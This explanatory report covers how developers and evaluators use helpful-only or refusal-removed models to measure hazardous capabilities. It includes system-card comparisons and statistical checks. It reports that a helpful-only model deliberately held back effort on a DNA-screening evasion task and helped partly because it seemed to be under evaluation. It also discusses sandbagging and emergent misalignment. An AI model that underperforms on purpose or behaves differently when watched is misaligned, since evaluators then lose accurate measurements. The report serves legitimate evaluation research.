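A developer can make a helpful-only model by taking a snapshot from before harmlessness training. The snapshot lacks whatever the released model learned afterward, which often includes skills as well as caution. Suppose the snapshot could answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and further training in reasoning raised the released model to 680. The snapshot's score would be 80 too low, even though nothing had damaged it. The developer can narrow that gap by giving the snapshot the same later training without the safety examples. The snapshot can also overstate the released model's capability if harmlessness training weakened a skill that the snapshot still has in full.

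Developers can also train a second model in parallel, from the same pretrained model but without the safety examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI made in roughly this way. OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the fine-tuning data, then trained the model to answer every request, using a reward model to score its responses.

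Filtering of this kind could leave a model with less training on hazardous subjects, because it could remove useful replies to requests that raise safety issues. A model trained to answer everything may also answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge, which adds errors to long written procedures.

The developer can also finish the model first and then train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The public Jinx models were made this way from other companies' releases. The helpful-only model then starts with every skill the released model has. Like any fine-tuning, the extra training can remove skills, add facts and change the model's style. A developer can limit the losses by mixing in examples from the original training data, which outsiders rarely have.

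A model trained without safety examples may still refuse some requests. OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of its reasoning model o3-mini without safety data. Wang and colleagues report that it still refuses in some domains, though it is often easier to jailbreak there than the ordinary o3-mini. The refusals may come from pretraining text, which now includes many conversations in which a chatbot declines a request. Evaluators therefore have to count refusals even in models trained without safety data.

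### What three system cards from 2026 report

When developers release a new model, they describe their tests in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The table compares how three system cards treat hazardous biology: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) |
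|---|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Several helpful-only snapshots, several safety-trained ones and the release candidate | The safety-trained model; OpenAI mentions no helpful-only version | An earlier helpful-only version for some tests, the final model for others |
| Score reported | Highest from any snapshot on automated tests | Ordinary score; on one test, also a score that counts refusals as successes | From the version chosen for each kind of test |
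| Likeness of helpful-only and released versions | Comparable on automated tests, in Anthropic's judgement | – | No direct comparison |
| Remaining reluctance | No explicit holding back found in 1,000 transcripts | Refusals and partial answers on one test | The helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or holding back |

Anthropic describes the helpful-only versions of Opus 4.6 as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". This could mean either that Anthropic left out the training or that it undid the training afterwards, and the two methods carry different risks.

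The company reported the highest score from any snapshot because some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. This is cautious, but it helps least on tests where the release candidate refuses often, which are the ones that need a helpful-only model. Suppose the release candidate could answer 70% of the questions on each of two tests, and the best helpful-only snapshot, slightly damaged by its training, could answer 62%. If the release candidate refuses nothing on the first test, the highest score is 70%, and the damage doesn't affect the result. If it refuses 60% of the questions on the second test, spread evenly, it scores 28%. The highest score is then the helpful-only snapshot's 62%, which is 8 points too low. Testing several helpful-only snapshots reduces this error only if they don't all have the same damage.

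Chance inflates the highest score among several snapshots. If five snapshots have the same true ability and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A company trying to show that its model falls below a danger threshold can accept this error, because it makes the claim harder to establish.

Anthropic also used the snapshots to look for tasks on which performance fell during training. It flagged eight of about 200 tasks because an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later one's 70th-percentile score. On three weapons-related tasks, the later safety-trained snapshots scored low because they often refused, while the helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse and scored highly. Without a helpful-only version, the company might have concluded that the model was losing ability.

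On two other weapons-related tasks, refusals were rare but some later snapshots still did worse. Anthropic had no clear explanation, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation in behaviour. Snapshots of one model can therefore differ for reasons other than refusal, which is a concern for the parts of the assessment that used only one snapshot. Red-teaming and uplift trials (which compare people with and without the model) take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version from earlier in training. It relied on the automated tests to argue that this version's dangerous abilities were comparable to the released model's. That is reasonable evidence, but trials also depend on skills that automated tests may not measure, such as keeping track of a plan over a long conversation.

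To check for reluctance, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers. Researchers read the flagged transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. With no cases in 1,000, the true rate of sandbagging that this check can detect is probably below 0.3%. But the sample mixed helpful-only and safety-trained versions, so the upper limit for the helpful-only version alone is higher. Anthropic also acknowledges that the check could easily miss a model that held back subtly without mentioning it in its reasoning.

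### Claude Mythos 5 and the missing comparison

In June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model to date in two forms with the same weights. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers that intercept requests on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards but keeps its harmlessness training, so it isn't a helpful-only model. Anthropic used a separate, earlier helpful-only version for expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for automated tests relevant to novel weapons and for an exercise in defending crops, because refusals did not lower scores on these tasks.

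Anthropic did not directly compare the two versions' performance, though it expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The comparison would have mattered more here than for Opus 4.6. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can replace the scarce experts that such work requires. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. A small difference in ability between the versions could change the decision when a model is near the threshold, but not when it is far below.

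The strongest sign of ability came from the final model. In the crop exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imagined plant disease. Two of the three teams led by general microbiologists did better than all three teams led by plant-disease specialists, which suggests the model made up for the missing expertise. But experts who used the earlier helpful-only version on chemical weapons tasks reported arithmetic errors, inconsistent estimates and plans that stopped meeting constraints over long sessions.

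Part of that contrast could come from using the helpful-only version as a stand-in. An earlier snapshot might be worse at long tasks, and removing harmlessness training might have damaged the skills those tasks need. Weapons work may also be harder for the model than crop protection, and the two exercises used different people and scoring. The published results can't separate these explanations. Running the crop exercise on the helpful-only version as well would have helped separate them, because neither version has a reason to refuse it.

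The trials are too small to detect a modest loss of capability. In the chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Differences between the ten people would hide a difference of a few points between two versions of a model.

Anthropic also looked for reluctance in the helpful-only version. It had Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, grade a random sample of transcripts, and researchers reviewed nine that scored high for holding back or other concerning behaviour. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a proper attempt. In two, on a task about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, it reasoned that it should not try too hard. In the last, it decided not to game a benchmark.

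Anthropic argues that this probably had little effect on its conclusions, because the model's hesitation did not appear to make its answers materially worse, the model usually told the user about weaknesses in its work, and several of the most important tests involved nothing harmful. The point about disclosing weaknesses is more convincing for red-teaming than for automated tests, because an expert who learns that an answer is deliberately incomplete can ask for a better one, while an automated test scores whatever the model submits. On the DNA task, the company couldn't tell whether the stated intention had changed the result, since models make similar trade-offs just to complete that task.

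In some transcripts, one reason the model gave for helping was that it seemed to be in an evaluation. It might hold back more if the same task looked like a genuine request, so the helpful-only version could score well on a recognisable test and still refuse some requests in a realistic trial.

### OpenAI's two scores for GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster and less capable counterpart of GPT-5.5 Thinking. On a multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory know-how, the model sometimes refused or gave a safe completion that didn't fully answer the question. OpenAI published the original score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal and safe completion as a success. The original score is below the experts' consensus score of 80%, and the adjusted score is just above it.

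A lower and an upper score together are more informative than the single upper score that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra, because readers can see how much the result depends on refusals. The two scores also allow for diluted answers, provided that OpenAI's graders recognise them. But they don't show whether the model matches the experts. Suppose the experts score 80%, and the model answers 76 of 100 questions correctly and withholds answers to 8. Its ability lies between 76% and 84%, so it reaches the experts' level only if it could have answered at least four of the eight correctly. A good helpful-only version could settle that, and even a slightly damaged one would give some evidence about those eight questions.

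The uncertainty did not affect OpenAI's decision, because the company treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry anyway. It would have mattered if the company had used the test to show that a model was below the threshold.

Even the higher score may understate the model's ability. Counting refusals as successes corrects for reluctance, but it doesn't improve the answers the model did give, and OpenAI notes that better prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding could bring out more ability than its tests did. For cybersecurity, OpenAI ran the model with more reasoning than the released version uses, to measure its maximum capability. This improves elicitation, but it doesn't show whether the model still performed below its full ability.

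OpenAI has used helpful-only models elsewhere, including the version of o3 that it compared with gpt-oss on biology. The tests of GPT-5.5 Instant therefore don't show how OpenAI tests its most capable models.

### When a change of character affects the score

Harmlessness training affects more than refusals, so a model without it can behave differently in other ways. For a study of how fine-tuning on bad advice on a narrow topic makes a model malicious in general, Wang and colleagues chose 44 prompts that might draw out malicious, illegal or unethical responses. The helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% on these prompts before any such fine-tuning. The score came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, rather than from misalignment across the prompts as a whole.

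OpenAI's filtering is a plausible explanation. Removing safety-related requests from the training data probably also removed examples of how to respond to someone in distress. If so, the problem was missing training data rather than a learned intent to harm. Rewarding the model for answering every request may have made the problem worse.

A change like this would hardly affect a multiple-choice virology test, where the model only picks letters and never interacts with a person. It could affect an uplift trial, in which people rely on the model for hours and may stop trusting it if it behaves cruelly or erratically. It could also affect tests of persuasion, because the helpful-only model may use unscrupulous arguments that the released model avoids, and so score higher. For an evaluator who wants to measure the released model's latent ability, the higher score is accurate if that model could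 use the same arguments but doesn't, and too high if the helpful-only training made the model better at manipulating people.

The most serious case would be a model that gives wrong answers on purpose, because an evaluator would mistake its deliberate errors for a lack of knowledge. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Both versions became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

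The starting model's behaviour made more difference in reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded versions of o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest this is because the model learns from its own responses in reinforcement learning. A grader could reward wrong answers by mistake on a hazardous subject that few people can check, so evaluators who use reinforcement learning to bring out a helpful-only model's abilities have an extra reason to check their graders.

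Anthropic found smaller changes in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. For its audit, it had another helpful-only model conduct about 1,450 simulated investigations of each version, looking for signs of misaligned goals. The helpful-only version largely kept the final model's very low rate of taking harmful actions on its own initiative. The biggest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views, because it often recognised that helping with misuse would be wrong and then helped anyway. The audit and OpenAI's 44 prompts measured different things, so they don't show which company's method changes a model's character less. The audit does make it unlikely that misaligned goals in the helpful-only version distorted Anthropic's biology results.

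### The 2025 proposal to publish both results

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies test each model before and after applying safety measures, and report both results. They argued that some decisions require both. If a model has no dangerous capabilities but often complies with dangerous requests, it may be safe to release, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one. If a model has dangerous capabilities and often complies, the developer should strengthen its safeguards before any release.

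*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a chemistry experiment in which o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on mildly worded questions, but GPT-4o complied far more often with openly dangerous ones. Under the paper's illustrative cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, o1 could be suitable for release through OpenAI's own servers, while GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards.

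Their survey of practice at the time found that companies rarely published both kinds of result:

- OpenAI gave detailed comparisons for o1, the best reporting in the survey.
- Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining how often they refused, and gave no results for the released versions.
- Google tested only the safety-trained version of Gemini 1.5. It noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors but didn't say how often.
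- Meta reported in one sentence that it had not detected meaningful help for malicious users from Llama 3.1, without saying which version it had tested. In separate cybersecurity tests, versions described as having no guardrails still refused.
- DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no detailed evaluation of either kind.

Google's omission mattered because results for the safety-trained version couldn't show what Gemini 1.5 would do for customers who removed its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues point out that removing them was trivial, because customers could fine-tune the model through Google's cloud service at the time with no restrictions on the training data.

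Anthropic now describes what it removes from its helpful-only models, names the tests that use them and publishes some evidence of their remaining reluctance. In July 2026, it reported that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused to run an influence campaign, and that the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run one autonomously. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model could have run one. Anthropic used a helpful-only version again when it ran this evaluation on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

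OpenAI's reporting on GPT-5.5 Instant is less complete than what Bowen and colleagues found for o1, since both biology scores come from the safety-trained model.

Regulation has since moved in the direction they wanted. When they wrote, the second draft of the EU's code of practice would have required companies to compare a model's risk with and without safety measures. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did not explicitly require companies to report both. The final EU code includes the commitment, described earlier, to give evaluators adequate access to the versions with the fewest safety measures.

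### What outside evaluators can check

Bowen and colleagues used mildly worded questions because they had no access to model versions without safety measures. They found that most outside evaluators also lacked this access. METR tested the released versions of several OpenAI models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute tested the released versions of four leading models. In their July 2025 summary, Bowen and colleagues called for government institutes to have access to versions without safety measures, under strict security.

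Anthropic now gives external evaluators versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and uses their findings in its release decisions. For Mythos 5, a panel of biological defence specialists from the consultancy Deloitte helped red-team the helpful-only version. Anthropic still ran most of its evaluations itself.

Outside testing doesn't always produce public evidence. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a formal partnership. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, and the company doesn't publish the results. That may be the right way to handle nuclear secrets, but it means other researchers can't use those tests to judge how well a helpful-only model represents the original.

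The main reason to trust helpful-only models is that developers can remove refusals without the crude edits available to outsiders, give the model the same tools and reasoning time as the original, and run both versions side by side. In the Opus 4.6 results, a helpful-only version also succeeded on tasks where refusals had lowered the safety-trained model's score. A carefully made helpful-only model is therefore probably a better stand-in than an ablated one, although no published test compares the two when both are made from the same original. But most of these advantages depend on work that outsiders can't see, and the Mythos 5 assessment shows that a developer may not run the most useful comparison even when it has both versions.

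An outside evaluator with access to both the helpful-only and released versions could give them the same demanding, harmless tasks. Without knowing how the developer made them, this would show whether the helpful-only version had lost general skills or came from a weaker snapshot. An evaluator who has only the helpful-only version can measure its refusals and its score, but not how closely it matches the released model. Even with both versions, an evaluator can't rule out that the helpful-only version gained ability on hazardous subjects, because the released model refuses the questions that would reveal the difference. The evaluator has to rely on the developer to disclose whether the helpful-only training included answers to such questions.

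## What to check before trusting a score

An evaluator who treats a refusal-removed model's score as the original's capability assumes four things: the removal destroyed no relevant ability, it added none, the modified model no longer holds back, and the elicitation was adequate. The evaluator can at least partly check each assumption. The first checks need only harmless tasks and access to both models, so the evaluator can discard a badly damaged model before running the hazardous test.

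### Comparing both models on harmless tasks

An evaluator can check for capability loss by giving the original model and the version with its refusals removed the same harmless tasks, with the same prompts, tools and reasoning time, and recording which model gets each item right. The tasks should include hard reasoning, programming and long procedures, because these can expose damage that short multiple-choice tests miss. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on practices among its member AI developers, also recommends using the same prompting techniques on every model in a comparison.

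The original model may refuse some harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. In Young's 2026 study, 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer of 350 harmless prompts than their originals did. If the original refuses an item and the edited model gets it right, the result looks like a gain in ability and can offset a real loss on other items. The evaluator should therefore leave out items that either model refused and report how many there were.

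Suppose 1,000 items remain, with these results:

| | Stand-in right | Stand-in wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 652 | 48 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 270 |

The original scores 70.0% and the stand-in 68.2%, a net loss of 1.8 points. The items that both models got right or both got wrong don't contribute to that loss, so its uncertainty depends almost entirely on the 78 items where they differ. If the original alone is right on *b* of *n* items and the stand-in alone is right on *c*, the standard error is

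√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

The standard error here is √(78 − 0.3) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.9 points. The 95% interval is 1.8 ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.1 to 3.5 points.

Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison much more precise. If the evaluator had tested each model on a separate set of 1,000 items and got the same scores, the standard error would have been about 2.1 points, and the interval would have run from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 2.2.

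Before running the test, the evaluator should set a margin, which is the largest loss that would not change the decision. The result meets a margin of 4 points because the whole interval lies below it. It doesn't meet a margin of 2 points because the loss could be as large as 3.5. The loss could also be less than 2 points, so the test can't show whether the stand-in is too damaged to use.

The right margin depends on how close the hazardous score is to the danger threshold. If the threshold is 65%, a loss of 4 points would not affect the decision when the stand-in scores 40%, but it could when the stand-in scores 62%.

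The stand-in should meet the margin on each kind of task, because an average can hide a serious loss. A stand-in that loses 15 points on programming and nothing on four other benchmarks loses only 3 points on average. Meeting every margin shows only that removing the refusals did not damage the skills these tasks use. Skills the model uses mainly on hazardous subjects could still be damaged.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

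Evaluators often report that two models' scores did not differ significantly and treat the models as equal. A significance test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally able. For a split of 48 to 30, an exact test gives about 5.4%. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the evaluator would report no significant difference, although the loss could be as large as 3.5 points. (The interval narrowly excludes zero because it uses an approximation that is slightly less strict than the exact test.)

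Smaller tests make a significant difference harder to find. Suppose the evaluator uses only 100 items. The original gets 5 right that the stand-in misses, and the stand-in gets 3 right that the original misses. The net loss is 2 points, but the interval runs from a gain of about 3.5 points to a loss of about 7.5. The difference is far from significant, yet the stand-in may have lost more than a tenth of its ability. Someone who wanted to claim that a removal did no damage could get a non-significant result just by testing very few items.

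When the stand-in has to meet a margin, a small test makes it more likely to fail, because a wide interval is likely to extend past the margin. This gives the evaluator a reason to add items. If the two models kept disagreeing on 7.8% of items and the observed loss were 1 point, about 3,000 items would be enough to meet the 2-point margin. If the observed loss stayed at 1.8 points, it would take about 75,000 items, and it would make more sense to look for a less damaging way to remove refusals than to write more items.

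### Controls and divergence

A control helps show whether lower scores on harmless tasks come from removing refusal specifically or from changing the weights at all. If refusal was removed by ablation, the control is another copy of the original model with a random direction deleted at the same layers and strength. If it was removed by fine-tuning, the control is another copy trained for the same number of steps on harmless requests, with replies of similar length and style.

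Suppose the stand-in loses 6 points on the harmless tasks. If the control loses about 6 too, the damage probably comes from editing or training in general, and harmless tasks should give a fair idea of its size. If the control loses only 1 point, removing refusal seems to have damaged the skill itself. That is worse, because the damage may be greater on hazardous tasks, where refusal and skill are most likely to overlap.

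The evaluator also needs to check the controls. FAR.AI's training on mostly harmless conversations also eroded refusal, so the evaluator has to confirm that the control still refuses as often as the original. One random direction may be unusually harmful or harmless, so it is better to try several. The evaluator should run the same range of tests on the control as on the stand-in, because deleting even a random direction can do damage. In most of the cases that Nguyen and colleagues tried, doing so made a model worse at recognising replies it had been forced to begin.

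Saving a model can change it. Young's edited versions of Qwen3.5-4B lacked 15 of the original's weight arrays and stored 48 others at lower precision, which by itself altered the probabilities the model assigned to text. Testing an unedited copy saved with the same software would show how much of an apparent loss comes from saving.

Divergence between the stand-in and the original over whole answers is further evidence, and it tracked capability loss moderately well in Young's study. The evaluator can measure it on the original's answers to the long harmless tasks, including any written reasoning, because damage to long reasoning is one of the main concerns. A stand-in that diverges much more than its control needs closer testing, but one with low divergence may still have lost ability.

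### Counting withheld answers

An evaluator testing a model whose refusals were removed has to count the remaining refusals and diluted answers on the hazardous test itself, because rates on other prompts can be very different. The count should exclude any prompt used to edit the model. Young found that 44 of the 972 harmful test prompts exactly or nearly matched prompts from the collection used for the edits, and reported results with and without them.

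The evaluator should also report the stand-in's refusal rate on the items that the original refused. If the original refused 600 of 1,000 items and the stand-in refuses 30 of those 600 and no others, the stand-in's refusal rate is 3% overall but 5% on the items for which the evaluator needed a stand-in.

The token limit needs to be high enough for the model to finish each answer, and the 512-token limit in Young's study often wasn't. Young sorted responses into broken text, refusals, finished answers and answers that reached the limit. An evaluator also needs a category for diluted answers, which are hard to recognise if many answers are cut off.

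METR's guidelines for testing AI agents (METR, 2024) help sort these cases. METR separates "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, from "spurious" ones, which do not reflect the model's underlying capability and are easy to correct. It counts ethical refusals as spurious, along with what it calls laziness, such as doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else do the rest, or describing how to do a task instead of doing it. A spurious failure should recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to detect and correct it.

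By that standard, a recipe with no oven temperature looks like a spurious failure, because anyone can see that the temperature is missing and ask for it. If the model then gives the right figure, it had the knowledge and left it out. A recipe with far too much salt is a real failure, because only someone who knows about baking would notice the error.

METR allows evaluators to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch it and continue from the same point, or count the attempt as a success. If an answer leaves out a detail, asking the model for it is better than counting the answer as a success, because the model may not know it. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that the result will be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and may be too low if they miss failures that were easy to fix.

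On a large test, a judge has to do most of the sorting, so people need to check a sample of its labels, including some responses it passed as full answers. Suppose the judge labels 50 of 1,000 responses as withheld and the other 950 as full answers. People check all 50 and agree with 45. They then check a random 150 of the other 950 and find 6 refusals or diluted answers that the judge missed. That is 4%, which implies about 38 missed among the 950. The best estimate is therefore 45 + 38 = 83 withheld responses, or 8.3%, instead of the judge's 5%. Because people checked only 150 of the 950, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 13%.

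The stand-in fails this check if the withheld answers could move its score across the threshold. For example, if it scores 60% and withholds answers to 8.3% of the questions, its score could rise to 68.3% if all those answers were right. It would then fail the check with a threshold of 65% but pass with one of 75%. We can't tell from the number of withheld answers how many the model would have got right.

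### Calibrating matched harmless tasks

A stand-in may also give poor answers that neither the judge nor the people checking it recognise as diluted. A much lower score on the hazardous tasks than on matched harmless ones can reveal this. But the gap means little unless the two sets are equally difficult, and the original model can't be used to check whether they are because it refuses the hazardous tasks.

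Human experts can attempt both sets of tasks to check whether they are equally difficult. Suppose the experts average 80% on the harmless tasks and 78% on the hazardous ones, while the stand-in scores 75% and 55%. Judging by the experts' scores, difficulty explains only about 2 points of the stand-in's 20-point gap. The stand-in may be holding back, its knowledge of the subject may be damaged, or the original may never have learned the material. The evaluator can't treat 55% as the original's capability without ruling out or measuring the first two.

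Scores from other models can also help an evaluator match hazardous items with harmless ones of similar difficulty. NIST, the US standards agency, tested a statistical method that estimates how difficult each item is and how uncertain the scores are, using 22 language models and three benchmarks. An evaluator could use these difficulty estimates for matching, but they should come only from responses that attempted the question. Otherwise, an item that many models refuse would look harder than it is. Separately, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to benchmark testing, with public comments open until 31 March 2026.

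### Comparing several stand-ins

Different ways of removing refusals tend to cause different problems, so an evaluator learns more from several stand-ins made in different ways than from one. *The Elicitation Game* illustrates this with models trained to hide an ability behind a password. Fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability best. Putting worked examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked reasonably well, but steering the model's activations did not work. An evaluator who tried only steering might have concluded that the ability wasn't there.

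If an ablated model and a fine-tuned model get similar scores on the hazardous test, a low score is less likely to be the result of damage from one method. Both models could still share a weakness that neither method removed, such as a tendency to leave out details. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, at least one score misrepresents the original model's capability. The evaluator should also repeat each method, because in Young's study a second run of the same search changed a typical model's refusal rate by about 9 points.

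Taking the highest score helps against understatement, and METR recommends using the version of a model that performs best. Suppose the original could answer 65% of the questions, and three stand-ins answer 50%, 58% and 62% because they are damaged and reluctant to different degrees. All three scores are too low, so the highest is closer to the truth than the average of 57%. This works only if no stand-in learned new answers in training. If one did, the highest score may come from that model and overstate the original's capability.

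But the highest of several scores is also likely to have been raised by luck. Suppose ten stand-ins can each answer 60% of the questions, and the evaluator tests each on a different random set of 100. The standard error of each score is about 4.9 points, and the highest score will average about 67.5%. With 1,000 questions each, the highest will average about 62.4%. If all ten answer the same questions, some of the luck affects every score equally, so the highest is inflated less.

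The evaluator can avoid most of this inflation by choosing the best stand-in on one half of the test and reporting only its score on the other half. The evaluator still benefits from choosing a less damaged model, but the reported score excludes that model's luck on the first half. Because the score comes from only half the test, its random error is larger.

Counting a question as solved if any of the stand-ins gets it right would inflate the score. Five models guessing independently and at random among four options would together "solve" about 76% of a multiple-choice test (1 − 0.75⁵).

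### Checking for added ability

A safety-trained model rarely refuses every question on a hazardous test, so it can be compared directly with the version that has refusals removed on the questions it does answer. Suppose the original answers 400 of 1,000 questions. Among those 400, the original gets 10 right that the modified version gets wrong, and the modified version gets 34 right that the original gets wrong. The modified version therefore scores 6 percentage points higher, (34 − 10) ÷ 400, with a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 9.2 points.

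If the stand-in shows no such gain on harmless tasks, either its training taught it something about the hazardous subject or the original was holding back. To judge which is more likely, the evaluator can read the original's answers to the 34 questions. If most of them left out a detail that the stand-in supplied, the original was probably holding back. The stand-in has probably learned new facts if most of the original's answers stated something false.

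A stand-in that shows no gain on these questions could still have learned answers to the other 600. The questions a model agrees to answer are also likely to be the least hazardous. The evaluator therefore needs to search the stand-in's training data for answers to the test, or ask the developer to do so.

METR says that models should not be trained on solutions to the test and that evaluators should leave out tasks a model has memorised. It asks evaluators to first find specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or a high score from a model that shows little understanding of the task. A high score alone isn't enough, because if it were, evaluators could discard the strongest signs of danger.

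Ablation deletes a direction without giving the model new text to learn from, so added ability is less of a concern. The comparison is still useful, because a lower score on the 400 questions would show that ablation had damaged the model's ability in the hazardous subject itself.

### Testing the elicitation

The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because no one can try every way of bringing out a model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites research finding that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends setting a suitable baseline, running a pilot study and fixing glaring failures.

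METR recommends that evaluators improve their prompts and tools on one set of tasks and then measure the model on another. It lists failures on easy tasks as a warning sign, since success should fall steadily as tasks get harder and such failures suggest poor elicitation. Large differences between attempts at the same task are another warning sign. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on six attempts, something other than its ability probably determines the result.

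The evaluator can also test the whole procedure on a model whose ability is known. METR suggests, but does not firmly require, using a password-locked model and checking that the lock does not change the final score. As in the experiments with artificial locks, the evaluator would learn more from a failure on this test than from a success.

In METR's last step, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it. If that team fails, it is more credible but still not certain that no such way exists. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives reasons why even fine-tuning could fall short. A model might do best with strategies unlike a person's, so training it to imitate human demonstrations would hold it back, or it might need more examples than the evaluator has.

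### How to report a failed check

A score can still be useful after a failed check, but what the evaluator can claim depends on the direction of the error.

| Result of the checks | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|
| All passed | An estimate of the original's capability, with its margin of error |
| Capability loss, withheld answers or weak elicitation, with no sign of added ability | A lower bound, with the size of each known defect |
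| Added ability, with the other checks passed | An upper bound on the original's capability |
| Added ability together with any of the other defects | Inconclusive |

For example, suppose a model with its refusals removed scores 60% on 1,000 hazardous questions, where the danger threshold is 65%, and shows no sign of added ability. On harmless tasks, it scores 68.2% and the original scores 70.0%. The true loss could be as large as 3.5 points, which would leave the modified model with 66.5 ÷ 70, or 95%, of the original's ability. After checking by hand, the evaluator estimates that the modified model withheld 2% of its answers.

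If damage were the only problem, the original could score up to 60 ÷ 0.95, or about 63%, which is below the threshold. If all the withheld answers would also have been right, it could score up to (60 + 2) ÷ 0.95, or about 65.3%, just above the threshold. The 60% also has a random error of about 3 points either way from the choice of questions. The evaluator should therefore report a lower bound of about 57%, give the size of both defects, and say that the test can't show whether the original is below the threshold.

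An evaluator who reported that result as "60%, below the threshold" would be treating a lower bound as an estimate and would not show readers that two small defects were enough to change the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that removing refusals damaged hazardous skills no more than harmless ones. If the control suggests that hazardous skills were damaged more, the evaluator can't rely on the 95% figure and should report only the lower bound.

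Sometimes the evaluator can't measure a defect. For example, if no one has compared the judge's ratings with people's, the share of withheld answers is unknown. A high score from such a test can still be a lower bound, but a low score is inconclusive. The report should name the missing check so that someone else can run it.

Evaluators also have some discretion over which attempts to repeat or leave out. METR says they should not use this discretion to lower the total score, and treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. A report should therefore give the score before and after any exclusions.

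Some of these details may be too sensitive to publish. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least say publicly whether a model crossed each danger threshold, and give their detailed methods and results to government institutes in confidence. The confidential report needs to include failed checks as well as scores, because a finding that a model stayed below a threshold is only as reliable as the stand-in model used in the test.

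The Frontier Model Forum says results may include error margins, because small differences can affect judgements about capability. It also suggests treating results as valid for only a limited time, since people often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release. A lower bound on the original model's capability still holds after such improvements, but a claim that the model falls below a threshold may not.

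### Where official guidance agrees and where it is silent

The Frontier Model Forum and METR both support much of this procedure. The Forum advises evaluators to check whether a low score reflects refusal or deliberate underperformance, repeat tests with varied prompts, and compare different kinds of assessment. It also recommends keeping "low-refusal models" for testing, possibly with extra training in the capability of concern. That training is appropriate for estimating what an attacker could achieve, but it undermines the second premise when the aim is to measure the original model's ability.

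Neither organisation's advice on refusals includes a test of whether removing them damaged the model. METR expects that small amounts of fine-tuning will remove ethical refusals. It asks that the tested model not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. This is a much weaker requirement than matching the original model, because a new model could lose a lot of ability and still outperform its predecessor.

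The Forum comes closer when it discusses snapshots from different points in training. It says an evaluator should test the released model or one very similar to it. Some developers test a nearby snapshot and use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable limits. The Forum does not yet consider these techniques reliable, so developers make cautious assumptions about how much capabilities might change. The same caution would make sense when a model with its refusals removed stands in for the original.

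METR calls its guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not run a full evaluation with them when it published them. UK AISI's summary of its protocol covers prompts, tools and experimental design but does not mention refusals. UK AISI does ask researchers to report negative as well as positive results, which would help others learn which removal methods failed.

Government guidance on benchmark testing has so far left most of these questions open. NIST said in its 2026 announcement that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), hosted on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results. For tests of AI agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including METR's.
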